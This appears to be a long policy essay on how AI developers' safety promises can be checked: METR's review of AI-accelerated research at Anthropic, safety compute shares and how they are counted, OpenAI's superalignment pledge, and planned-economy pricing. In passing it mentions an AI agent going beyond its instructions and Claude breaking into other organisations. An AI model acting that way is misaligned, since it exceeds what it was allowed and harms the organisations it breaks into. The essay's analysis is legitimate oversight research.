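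OpenAI gave up a scheduled product launch, at a real cost that outsiders cannot quantify. But a company that cared only about profit might have made the same choice, because an agent that goes beyond its instructions is also a defective product, and another break-in would have brought lawsuits and more political attention.

### One threshold, judged by Anthropic and by METR

Outsiders rarely see a third party apply a developer's threshold to the developer's own data. METR did this in 2026 with Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Under the July wording, which applied during METR's work, progress had to be double both the rate expected without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to meet the threshold.

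METR had already objected to how Anthropic argued that it was below the threshold. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

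A research note from METR (2026) in July tried to replace such surveys with a calculation. Its author, whose colleagues did not all agree, estimated that AI had more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic could get done. The starting point was that contributors were producing about eight times as much code as before. Researchers do not become eight times as productive as a result, because they also do other work and because they write more code once it becomes cheap. The note links the quantities in two equations:

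U = [β·g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1)) and M = g^σ ÷ U^(σ−1)

Here U is the gain in a researcher's overall output, β is the share of time researchers used to spend coding, g is how much faster an hour of coding has become, σ is how easily code can substitute for other work, and M is the observed increase in code, a factor of 8. If β is 1/3, the equations give U = 2 both when σ is 2 (with g = 4) and when σ is close to 1 (with g = 8). The author can therefore estimate the gain without knowing σ, which nobody can observe directly. The result still depends on whether the additional code is as useful as the old, and doubling researchers' output does not usually double the rate of progress.

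Anthropic's next risk report, in August, had a public and a private version, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

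Both versions can be true, but they give readers different impressions. An uncertain estimate of 1.97 means the chance of being past 2 is not far from even, while a reader told "not yet" would probably assume it was small. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the document in which it publishes a model's test results), Anthropic still found no sustained twofold speed-up attributable to AI. Mowshowitz gives the card's estimate as at least 1.5.

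METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. Its staff spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that about 80% of the acceleration was due to AI, and called that guess substantially uncertain.

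The main public evidence for the doubling is METR's estimate that benchmark scores have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's system card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, had given a figure of 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased Anthropic models, so people who looked only at released models would have seen less acceleration.

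The estimate also depends on choices in the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across the alternatives METR tried. Including every developer's models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR offered two explanations, that the index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. If the index did understate the earlier models, part of the measured acceleration is not real.

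The philosopher Toby Ord reached 1.4 by a different method, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and such runs tend to bring a one-off jump in ability. Without that jump, the line rises less steeply. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but this may not address Ord's argument, because compute can grow steadily on average and still arrive in one large step. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that Anthropic had redacted METR's main reasons for its conclusion and left only the scores.

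Outsiders cannot settle this disagreement, because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative from the public version. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions and say how much they relied on redacted material. It warned that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal. METR considered the best-known figure in the public version, that staff using the newest model felt about twelve times as productive, very weak evidence.

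Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that from her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy, the threshold looked as if it "has already been crossed". In its companion review, METR was more cautious, calling a crossing by 15 July plausible. METR also found that the public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted by Scripps News.

METR's central figures support the cautious version. They put the new rate of progress at twice the old one and attribute 80% of the increase to AI. Without AI, progress would then be 1.2 times the old rate, so AI makes it only about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2 ÷ 1.2). For AI to double the rate with the same share of the increase, the new rate would have to be about 2.7 times the old one. METR considered that possible, but it is well above METR's best estimate. The calculation relies on METR's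 guess of 80% and leaves out what Anthropic expected from its next models.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, replied the same day. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what drove the acceleration would have given away commercial secrets and "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". The concern about a roadmap is serious, because a detailed account of how to speed up research would increase the danger that METR was trying to measure. The redactions also protect the company from rivals and critics, and outsiders cannot tell how many of them each motive explains.

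McCandlish promised a report within weeks on the speed of progress inside Anthropic, including where the company stood against its own policy. Anthropic disclosed part of this sooner, in the documents for its sale of shares. It had told investors on 2 November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November it told them that it had met it. Zinner points out that only a day earlier, Anthropic had written in its system card for Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because Anthropic based its declaration on the overall rate of progress and on future models.

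The threshold was probably not the only reason for this declaration. METR had published its findings five days earlier. The same amended filing also set the price range for a share offering of up to $64.4 billion, and a company selling shares can be sued for misleading investors. Without METR's findings and the share sale, Anthropic might still have reached the same conclusion, but perhaps later and in a document that fewer people read.

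Anthropic had planned to make its models much harder to steal, and to monitor everything that happened in its own AI development, by the time it reached this threshold. Rodriguez notes that the company said in its filing only that it was evaluating the implications. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models three weeks after releasing Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

### Scores for promises made to governments

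Developers had made promises of this kind before most of them had frameworks. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test their models before release, protect the weights and report publicly on what the models could do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) turned these commitments into a detailed scoring rubric and looked for public evidence that each company had met it.

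OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was only a little over half. The weakest area was the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero. The scores measure what companies disclosed, so a company with excellent security would also score zero if it published nothing about it. Companies have good reason to keep some details of their security secret, but they could disclose that an outside firm had checked it. The researchers recommended that companies publish, in a form others can verify, how they keep each promise.

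The promises companies made in Seoul in 2024 are easier to assess because each company agreed to publish a framework by a set date. Twelve of the twenty signatories had one by December 2025. Gallagher records that xAI published a draft that was largely placeholders in February 2025 and a fuller version six months after its deadline.

These records suggest that companies keep promises to publish or test something more reliably than promises that would hold back a product. They do not show how the companies would have behaved without those promises. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy and whom Gallagher quotes, has said that a binding promise created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" inside the company. He does not think this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions.

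### Anthropic's sacrifices

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, publicly asked what kind of company Anthropic was. The occasion was a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress, which would have overridden parts of state AI law. Mowshowitz lists Calvin's nine complaints:

- an in-house team designing chips
- deals for about $500 billion of computing power
- Claude's growing share of AI development work
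- heavy spending of computing power on speeding up AI research
- the end of the commitment to pause
- a separate, weaker framework for legal compliance
- a letter to Congress that played down Claude's break-ins at other organisations
- the comment "you can't do safety from second place"
- the bill itself

Amodei replied that the first four were ordinary business, defended the changes to the frameworks as necessary flexibility, and admitted that the company could have handled the last three better. He listed steps Anthropic had taken for safety over the past year at a high commercial cost, and argued that they far outweighed Calvin's list.

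These acts count as costly signals only if a less careful company would have found them more burdensome or less worthwhile. The table applies this test to the main items in Amodei's defence.

| What Anthropic did | What it cost | Would a less careful company have done it? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict biological filters | Customers in biomedical research | Probably not. It would lose the same customers and care less about the attacks prevented. |
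| Held Mythos back from February to June | Part of a lead of several months | Probably not for as long, unless it feared blame for an attack or was short of computing power. |
| Supported California's Senate Bill 53 | Political risk | Less likely, since it would have more to change in order to comply. |
| Called for government power to block releases | Public attacks | Less likely, if it expected the power to become law and its own models to be blocked. |
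| Clashed with the US Department of War | A threat to the company's future | Probably not, though the dispute was not about a risk threshold. |
| Backed controls on chip exports to China | Friction with suppliers | Quite possibly, because the controls also hold back Chinese rivals. |
| Refused to sell to Chinese-controlled companies | Short-term sales | Possibly, because it also keeps rivals from studying its models. |
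| Published long safety reports | Staff time | Yes, if outsiders could not check the important claims. |
| Gave 5% of stock to a public benefit fund | The value of the stock | Possibly. The gift costs a careless company no more than a careful one. |

The biological filters are the best evidence on the list. Anthropic pays for them every day, researchers whose questions it refuses can confirm that the filters exist, and competitors advertise looser ones, which shows that a company can choose otherwise. A rival with looser filters may believe that its models are less dangerous, so the comparison is better evidence of how seriously Anthropic takes this risk than of how careless the others are.

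Anthropic's support for regulation looks weaker given its later conduct. A law that requires published safety frameworks should burden a careless developer more than a careful one. But shortly before Senate Bill 53 took effect, Anthropic reduced the burden the law could place on it by publishing the separate compliance framework that Calvin complained of. Gallagher describes this framework as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards for them. Amodei answers that the company needs flexibility, which is reasonable for details that change quickly but does not explain why the binding document should be the vaguer of the two.

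Calvin's first four items fail the same test in the other direction. Careful and careless companies alike want chips, computing power and faster research, so buying them reveals little about whether Anthropic is careful. Amodei's "race to the top" strategy even requires such purchases, because he believes that a careful company has much more influence on the industry when its models are among the best. Anthropic's spending can't prove or refute that belief.

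The spending affects how credible a future promise to pause would be. Observer reports that Anthropic's filing of 10 November disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, of which $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027. That is about $5.9 billion a month, which the company owes whether or not it has a new model to sell. Each such contract makes stopping more expensive, even if Anthropic's leaders are as careful as before.

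Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the original October filing as a sign that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. He thought the company would accept outside evaluators unilaterally but wanted everything else to apply across the industry, and that it was playing down to investors its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The halt to general releases that began on 30 November does not fit that reading well, though it may have carried less financial risk than it would have a month earlier. Trading in Anthropic's shares was due to begin on 19 November, according to Playtech.ro's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, so if the sale went to plan, the company already had the money. The halt also leaves Anthropic free to use its newest models in its own research, the activity the threshold concerns.

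## What a safety budget says about risk and how it is counted

Anthropic has committed to spend $900.9 billion, nearly all of it on computing, and an outsider might reasonably ask how much of that computing will go to safety. Even if a developer answered honestly and everyone agreed on what counts as safety work, the outsider would still need to know why the developer chose that amount.

### What an honest budget reveals

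Consider a developer that cares only about its own money and spends s billion dollars on safety. Without any spending, its model has a probability p₀ of causing a disaster, which would cost the developer L billion dollars. Spending lowers the probability to p₀·e^(−ks), where k measures how effective the spending is. If k is 0.5 per billion dollars, each billion removes about 39% of the remaining risk. The developer minimises what it spends plus what it expects to lose:

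s + L·p₀·e^(−ks)

At the minimum, one more dollar of spending saves exactly one dollar of expected loss, so k·L·p₀·e^(−ks) = 1. Solving for s gives the budget, and the same equation gives the residual risk:

s = ln(k·p₀·L) ÷ k and residual risk = 1 ÷ (kL)

If k·p₀·L is 1 or less, even the first dollar isn't worth spending, and the residual risk is p₀. The table applies the formulas to five invented developers.

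| Developer | Risk before spending | Own loss from a disaster | k, per $1 billion | Budget | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | $200 billion | 0.5 | $4.6 billion | 1% |
| B | 20% | $100 billion | 0.5 | $4.6 billion | 2% |
| C | 1% | $200 billion | 0.5 | 0 | 1% |
| D | 10% | $200 billion | 1 | $3.0 billion | 0.5% |
| E | 10% | $200 billion | 0.1 | $6.9 billion | 5% |

Developers A and B have the same budget, but B's residual risk is twice as high. C spends nothing and is as safe as A, because its model was never very dangerous. E has the largest budget and the highest residual risk, because its safety methods hardly work. The size of a budget depends on how dangerous the model is, how much the developer stands to lose and how well its methods work, and an outsider who sees only the total cannot tell how much each factor contributed.

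An increase in the budget is just as ambiguous. If A's next model is twice as dangerous, A will spend another $1.4 billion and end up with the same 1% risk as before. If A's own loss from a disaster doubles instead, A will spend the same extra amount, but its residual risk will fall to 0.5%.

The formula leaves out losses that fall on other people. Suppose a disaster at A would cost everyone else $1,800 billion, for a total of $2,000 billion. To minimise the total cost to society, A would have to spend $9.2 billion, which would cut the risk to 0.1%. The extra $4.6 billion would reduce expected losses by $18 billion, but A itself would save only $1.8 billion, so it stops at a 1% risk. A could therefore publish an accurate budget that is half of what the public would want.

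The developer also has to estimate p₀ and k, and it could be wrong about both. If A believes that k is 0.5 but the true value is 0.25, its $4.6 billion will leave a risk of 3.2%.

### When a bigger budget buys more safety

The calculation assumes that the developer buys the most effective protection it can for its money. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, examines when that assumption holds. Redwood uses "safety budget" to mean how much usefulness a developer will give up for safety, including by holding a model back. Anthropic's delay of Mythos would therefore be a large sacrifice for safety in Redwood's sense, although it would barely show up in a budget measured in computing power.

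Redwood describes two situations in which the idea works well. In one, the developer has the same values and beliefs about risk as the person who wants more safety, but a competitor a year behind forces it to hurry. In the other, the developer cares less about the risks, but people with influence over it, such as employees who might resign, can bargain for changes up to some total cost. Such employees can choose which changes to ask for and, because they work there, can judge whether the company has made them. In both situations, a larger budget leads to more safety.

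The idea fails when the pressure comes from people whose beliefs differ from the developer's, such as regulators, the public or poorly informed staff, because the developer then has a reason to spend on whatever satisfies them. Suppose critics persuade A to add $1 billion to its budget. The money would cut the risk from 1% to 0.6% if A spent it on its usual methods, but only to 0.95% if A spent it on a project that critics like and that is a tenth as effective. Redwood thinks such cases are plausibly the more important ones, and that people who want more safety should then consider asking for specific actions, chosen partly for how easily outsiders can verify them.

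A legal limit on the yearly risk of an AI takeover would in principle restore the incentive to buy effective protection, but Redwood doubts that governments will impose one that works. It expects companies to run risks of 10% or 20% a year, which regulators would find intolerable if they believed the figures. It therefore expects any assessment that puts a company under a legal limit to be inaccurate.

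Redwood also points out that a developer with a bigger lead can afford to spend more on safety, provided that further gains in capability are worth less and less to it. The effect is weaker in practice because advances spread to rivals through products, hiring, conversation and hacking. A generous safety budget may therefore partly reflect a lead that the developer could lose.

### Anthropic's 6%

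In September 2026, Anthropic published measurements of how it allocated its computing power. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents them as a way to give the public and governments a better view of what happens inside the company. According to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026), the company looked at the week of 13 to 20 July. About 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development (R&D) went to safety work, such as alignment, evaluations and interpretability (the study of how models work internally). For research that AI agents directed, the safety share was 12%.

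KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story, reports that Anthropic counted work as capability work when it served safety and capability equally. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company called its estimates conservative and warned that computing power is an imperfect measure because some safety research depends more on people.

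The 6% and the 12% are shares of different totals, so the overall share can change when the mix of work changes, even if neither part's own share does. Suppose agents direct a quarter of the research computing. If 12% of their part and 6% of the whole go to safety, then so does 4% of the rest. If agents later direct half of the computing and each part keeps its own share, the overall figure will rise to 8%. An outsider might mistake this for a new commitment to safety.

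A single week is also a small sample. In its share-sale filing, Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" that it moves among research, model development, customers and internal use. Suppose a company uses 6 units of computing power for safety and 94 for other research, including 40 for one large training run. If those 40 units go to customers when the run ends, safety's share of research computing rises from 6% to 10% without any extra safety work. Nobody has shown that Anthropic picked a flattering week, but publishing the figure regularly would make that harder to do.

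Journalists who repeat such a figure can easily misstate what it is a percentage of. In the Bloomberg report *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary wrote that "6 to 12% of its computing resources" went to "safety monitoring". That wording replaces research computing with all computing, and safety research with the monitoring of models. The choice of total matters because customers use much of the computing that doesn't go to research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) estimates that paying customers account for no more than 27% to 38% of Anthropic's spending on computing. If research used 65% of the company's computing power, 6% of research computing would be 3.9% of the total.

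Anthropic suggested that other developers regularly publish comparable measurements, but acknowledged that there is no standard method. OpenAI's 20% monitoring overhead is not a comparable measurement, because a developer could have a high overhead and do very little safety research, or the reverse.

### What moves the share

How a developer counts mixed projects can change its safety share as much as a real change in spending can. Suppose a developer has 1,000 units of computing power and uses 600 for research. Of those 600, 30 go to work that only improves safety, 60 go to mixed projects that improve both safety and capability, and 510 go to work that only improves capability. One big training run uses 200 of the 510. The developer could truthfully publish any of these nine figures if it stated its definitions.

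| Work that counts as safety | Share of all computing (1,000) | Share of research computing (600) | Share of research without the big run (400) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-only work | 3% | 5% | 7.5% |
| The same plus half of dual-purpose work | 6% | 10% | 15% |
| The same plus all dual-purpose work | 9% | 15% | 22.5% |

The highest figure is more than seven times the lowest. The safety share also depends on which spending outside research counts as safety. If the company spends another 40 units on filters that screen customers' requests for signs of misuse, counting them as safety would raise the first figure from 3% to 7%. The filters do protect people, but spending on them also grows with sales, so a company's safety share would rise if it won many new customers.

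Which of the nine figures is most useful depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know how seriously a company takes safety might prefer the share of research computing, since research is where the company chooses between safety and faster progress. Someone comparing two companies' total effort would need the absolute amounts, because 3% of a very large company's computing can exceed 15% of a small one's.

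In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies publish a full breakdown of their computing use, perhaps every two weeks. Each company would log its workloads, convert different chips to a common unit and sort the results into categories. In their example, capability research takes 64% of computing power, non-capability research 4%, misuse filters 4%, serving customers 21% and idle chips 7%. A reader could calculate from these figures that the 4% for non-capability research is about 6% of all research computing. The company would also describe perhaps 30 non-capability projects, chosen at random with probability proportional to their size, and an outside auditor would check the disclosure.

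Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities as capability work, even if it also improves safety. Their rule is stricter than Anthropic's reported rule, under which a project mainly about safety could still count as safety work if it also made the model somewhat better.

### Rules for counting

Regulators face a similar problem when a law applies only to models that took more than a certain amount of money or computing power to develop, because developers then have a reason to report low totals. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles for such counts. Most of them also apply to safety budgets, though they were not written for that purpose.

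| Principle | What it means for counting a model's development | What it would mean for a safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Count everything the project used | Include abandoned versions and any models that helped to train the final one. | The total would include failed capability experiments, which lowers the share. |
| Leave out free, open resources | A model downloaded from the web adds nothing. | A company could not claim other people's free safety tools as its own spending. |
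| Leave out work that only reduces risks to society | Training a model to refuse criminal requests need not count. | Only this work would clearly qualify as safety. |
| Allow reasonable estimates | A developer may estimate the computing behind answers it buys from another company's model. | A developer could estimate how a mixed project divides, if it explained how. |
| Require itemised reports that others can audit | The developer justifies each estimate and exemption. | Readers could see which projects make up the share. |
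| Set separate limits for cost and computing | Data from human writers is expensive but uses no computing. | The company would report money and computing separately. |
| Update the rules regularly | Limits follow changes in technology. | The company would need to recalculate old figures when definitions change. |

Casper and colleagues illustrate the first principle with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. That figure left out the cost of training R1, a stronger model that DeepSeek used to teach V3. If a company left its failed capability experiments out of its total, the share of resources it spends on safety would look larger than it is.

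The third principle is meant to keep developers from avoiding safety work for fear of crossing a regulatory limit, but it also gives developers who want to stay under that limit a reason to label doubtful work as safety. Developers who want a high safety share have the same incentive, so one false label could serve both purposes. Casper and colleagues would require a rigorous, auditable justification that the work reduces risk without also improving capabilities, though they accept that grey areas will remain.

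Their sixth principle matters because computing power can be a poor guide to total effort. Suppose a company pays 100 safety researchers $1 million each and gives them $50 million of computing, while 400 capability researchers at the same salary use $2 billion of computing. Safety then accounts for 2.4% of the computing, 5.9% of the money and 20% of the researchers. Quoting only the first figure would understate the company's safety effort, while quoting only the last would hide how few experiments its safety team could run. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring how researchers spend their time and how much R&D money goes to capital such as chips, in order to track how far AI has taken over AI research. Publishing these figures alongside computing power would also make both kinds of selective reporting harder.

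### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI made the best-known promise of computing power for safety research in July 2023, when it announced a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. It pledged to give the team, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team.

The words "secured to date" based the amount on the computing OpenAI had in 2023, regardless of what it bought later, and OpenAI did not say in the pledge how it would spread that amount over the four years. To see how much this leaves open, suppose a company has 100 units of computing a year when it makes such a pledge, and that this amount doubles every year, for a total of 1,500 units over four years.

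| Reading of the pledge | Units over four years | Share of all computing in those years |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of everything the company uses | 300 | 20% |
| A fifth of the original 100 units, every year | 80 | 5.3% |
| A fifth of one year's original supply, spread over the period | 20 | 1.3% |

A member of the public who remembered only "20% for safety" would probably assume the first reading, although it fits the wording worst. Even under the third reading, the amount would have been large for a new research team in 2023. "Secured" is also vague, since it could include chips the company had ordered but not yet received.

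Leike resigned in May 2024, less than a year after the announcement. He wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and OpenAI dissolved the team that month. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to Leike's criticism by agreeing that the company had "a lot more to do" and saying it was committed to doing it, but he did not say how much computing power the team had received. Fortune later reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received close to 20% and that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more processors.

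The anonymous accounts don't establish that OpenAI would have missed the target, because three of the four years remained and the company could have delivered most of what it pledged at the end. But Leike's complaint was on the record, and he was in a position to know. OpenAI could have answered the reports with one number and an explanation of how it had counted. The pledge had no agreed schedule, so the people who accepted it in 2023 could not have shown a breach until 2027 at the earliest.

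### How much protection extra computing could buy

Leaving most of a safety budget until late would have its own drawback if safety research builds on itself. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a developer that divides its computing among capability research, safety research and customers. The danger is a permanent loss of human control over AI. The period of danger begins when AI can automate coding and ends when AI outperforms the best human experts, which takes 18 months if development proceeds at full speed.

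The reference case gives 50% of computing to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. Each month of safety research adds to a stock of knowledge S, which multiplies all later danger by e^(−S). Half of this learning happens without any dedicated computing, for example from studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share s:

learning relative to the reference case = ½ + ½·√(s ÷ 5%)

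Doubling the share from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth. Capability research has diminishing returns too. If the developer halves capability research's share, capability progress at any given moment slows to 71% of its former pace, and the danger period lasts 22.1 months instead of 18.

A regulator in the model then minimizes the chance of a catastrophe without delaying any stage of progress by more than a year or taking too much from customers. In the main case, customers can lose up to 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the 18 months. Under that limit, a developer that keeps its safety share constant over time and leaves capability research unchanged can set the share as high as 14.77%.

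The developer can do better by giving safety a larger share early, since early knowledge reduces all the danger that follows. With this timing, the extra safety work cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, the same sacrifice cuts it to 14%. An outsider who knew only the size of the sacrifice could not tell whether the remaining risk was 14% or 51%.

Gan mainly asks whether customers or capability research should give up the computing. Slowing research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability, but it also delays the better service that customers would get from the finished AI. The better choice depends on whether the research chips can serve customers afterwards. If they can do so at once, delay sacrifices a lot of service, and taking computing from customers removes more danger per unit of service lost (0.084, against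 0.062 for research). If none of the chips can serve customers, taking computing from research removes more (0.111). The two options are equal if customers end up with 63.5% of computing.

The answer also changes when research already takes more than about 64% of computing, because a small cut to it then causes little delay. Gan notes that, by one frontier developer's accounts, at least 73% of its computing spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. On his model, that would make capability research the better source. Some of the 73% may have gone to internal uses other than capability research, so the figure is only a rough guide to research's share.

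The probabilities come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan says they are not estimates. He set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, which is how he interprets the group's judgement. If a year of safety work reduced the risk by less, so would the extra computing. Gan also assumes that the danger ends after the 18 months, and that a regulator can see how the developer uses its computing and enforce the division. The case for doing more safety work early assumes that the danger ends, that learning depends on safety's share of computing rather than the amount, and that the limit on lost services treats all dates equally. The case may also fail if safety research quickly becomes more productive. A developer that reports only its average share over a year does not show whether it did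 the work early or late.

### Fixed shares and relabelling

Several proposals would replace the developer's own choice with a required minimum. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and co-authors proposed that developers spend at least a third of their R&D budgets on making AI safe and its use ethical. That share would be more than five times Anthropic's 6%, although Anthropic's figure covers only computing power. The AI Futures Project wants minimum shares of computing power set aside for customers and for safety research that the developer conducts openly.

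A fixed share is easy to state, and it limits a developer's freedom to cut safety work when competition gets harder. Gan finds that a regulator loses little by committing to a constant division before it knows how well safety research works, as long as safety work doesn't also speed up capability research. The spending model above points to the main weakness, which is that a developer whose model poses almost no danger would have to spend as large a share as one whose model is very dangerous, and either might spend it on methods that don't work.

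Making the requirement conditional would address part of this. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, suggests specifying which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks. If a company exceeded a threshold for one of these, policy would encourage it to move resources to safer research or to spreading the benefits of AI. Such a rule might, for example, require a company to use 25% of its research computing for safety once a model reached a stated capability level. But if the developer decides whether its model has reached that level, the cost of meeting the requirement gives it one more reason to decide that it hasn't.

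Relabelling is a problem for any fixed share. The developer in the earlier table spends 30 of its 600 research units on safety-only work and has to reach 25%. It can count its 60 units of dual-purpose work as safety, which brings the share to 15%. It can then argue that the big training run is product development, which shrinks the total to 400 and raises the share to 22.5%. If it can also describe 10 units of capability work as safety, it reaches 25% by changing its accounts but not how it uses its chips.

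Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want to restrict the computing that companies use to improve capabilities. They want a definition that would still work if companies changed or redescribed their activities to get around it. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does as capability work, but they allow exceptions so that companies can use the remaining computing for safety and the public keeps access to the models. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capability work than miss real capability work.

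This strictness would make relabelling harder under a minimum safety share as well. But it disadvantages safety research that also makes models more useful, such as work on getting them to follow instructions reliably. Under a cap, that research would have to compete for computing with projects that improve capabilities faster, and a developer in a race would have a reason to cut it first.

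## Administered prices in planned economies and inside companies

Safety researchers at an AI company usually can't bid against product teams for computing power, because managers decide how much each group gets. Planned economies allocated steel and coal in a similar way. Economists have argued for a century about how much anyone can learn from a number that an authority sets, and they usually start by comparing it with a market price.

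### How a market price carries information

If a flood closes a tin mine, the few people who know about it buy tin or hold on to what they have, which pushes the price up. Thousands of manufacturers who have never heard of the mine then use less tin because it costs more. Hayek (1945) used a similar example in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* and pointed out that the manufacturers don't need to know whether supply has fallen or someone has found a new use for tin.

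People who think a market price is wrong can trade against it. A dealer who expects tin to rise from $100 to $120 can buy at $100, and she loses money if she is mistaken. The price therefore combines the judgements of people who have something to lose, including many whom no official would think to ask. Hayek stressed local and temporary knowledge, such as which steamers are sailing half empty, which a shipper would know. Statisticians lose this knowledge when they lump together goods that differ in quality or location.

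An administered price is one that a seller, firm or authority sets without competing bids. The American economist Gardiner Means coined the term in 1935. *The Emergence of "the" Problem of Industrial Prices* (Stigler and Kindahl, 1970) quotes his definition, "a price set by administrative action and held constant for a period of time", and his example of General Motors fixing its wholesale price for six months or a year. Means tabulated 677 monthly price series from 1926 to 1933, a period that includes the worst of the Great Depression. Fourteen never changed, and 77 changed only one to four times.

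### Could planners find the right prices?

Ludwig von Mises, an Austrian economist, argued in 1920 that a socialist state could not calculate rationally. In his essay, translated in *Collectivist Economic Planning*, he accepted that planners might know which consumer goods people wanted, but they would still have to choose how to produce them. To decide whether a new railway is worth building, planners must compare the labour, iron and coal it would use with the transport costs it would save, all in a common unit. Money prices provide that unit. Owners create these prices by trading iron and coal with each other, but a state that owns every mine and mill has nobody to trade with and so lacks them.

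Some socialists proposed valuing goods in a planned economy by hours of labour. Mises answered with an example of two products that each take ten hours. The first uses two units of a raw material, which take an hour each to produce, plus eight hours of other work. The second uses one unit of the material and nine hours of other work. Both require the same labour, but the first uses twice as much of the material. A safety budget stated only in computing power has a similar flaw if skilled researchers are the scarcer resource.

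The Polish economist Oskar Lange argued in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (1936) that planners could find prices by trial and error. A central board would publish a list of prices for machines and materials, and factory managers would treat them as given. Managers would choose the cheapest method of production and increase output until making one more unit cost as much as its price. If factories ordered 120 tonnes of steel when mills were offering 100, the board would raise the price, and if steel piled up unsold, the board would lower it.

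Hayek answered Lange in a 1940 essay that he reprinted in *Individualism and Economic Order*. He argued that the board's prices would change late, because the board could act only after managers had reported and officials had checked the reports. The prices would also be coarse, because the board would have to set one price for a whole class of goods. Nobody would find it worthwhile to pay extra to relieve a sudden local shortage. An outsider who knew a cheaper method could not prove it by selling for less, because he would first have to persuade the board to lower the price.

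Hayek assumed for the sake of argument that socialist managers would be as capable and as keen to cut costs as capitalist ones. Even so, he argued, officials would have to judge each manager on what he could have done as well as on what he did. Managers would then care more about being able to prove that a decision was reasonable than about turning out to be right. The people who sign off an AI model's safety assessment could come under the same pressure and put their effort into documents that justify their decision.

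Lange's reply weakens Mises's claim that planners cannot calculate at all, since the planning board can start from any price and correct it. But Lange's method depends on errors quickly showing up as shortages or surpluses, and on someone being willing to act on them.

### Where the information goes when a price is fixed

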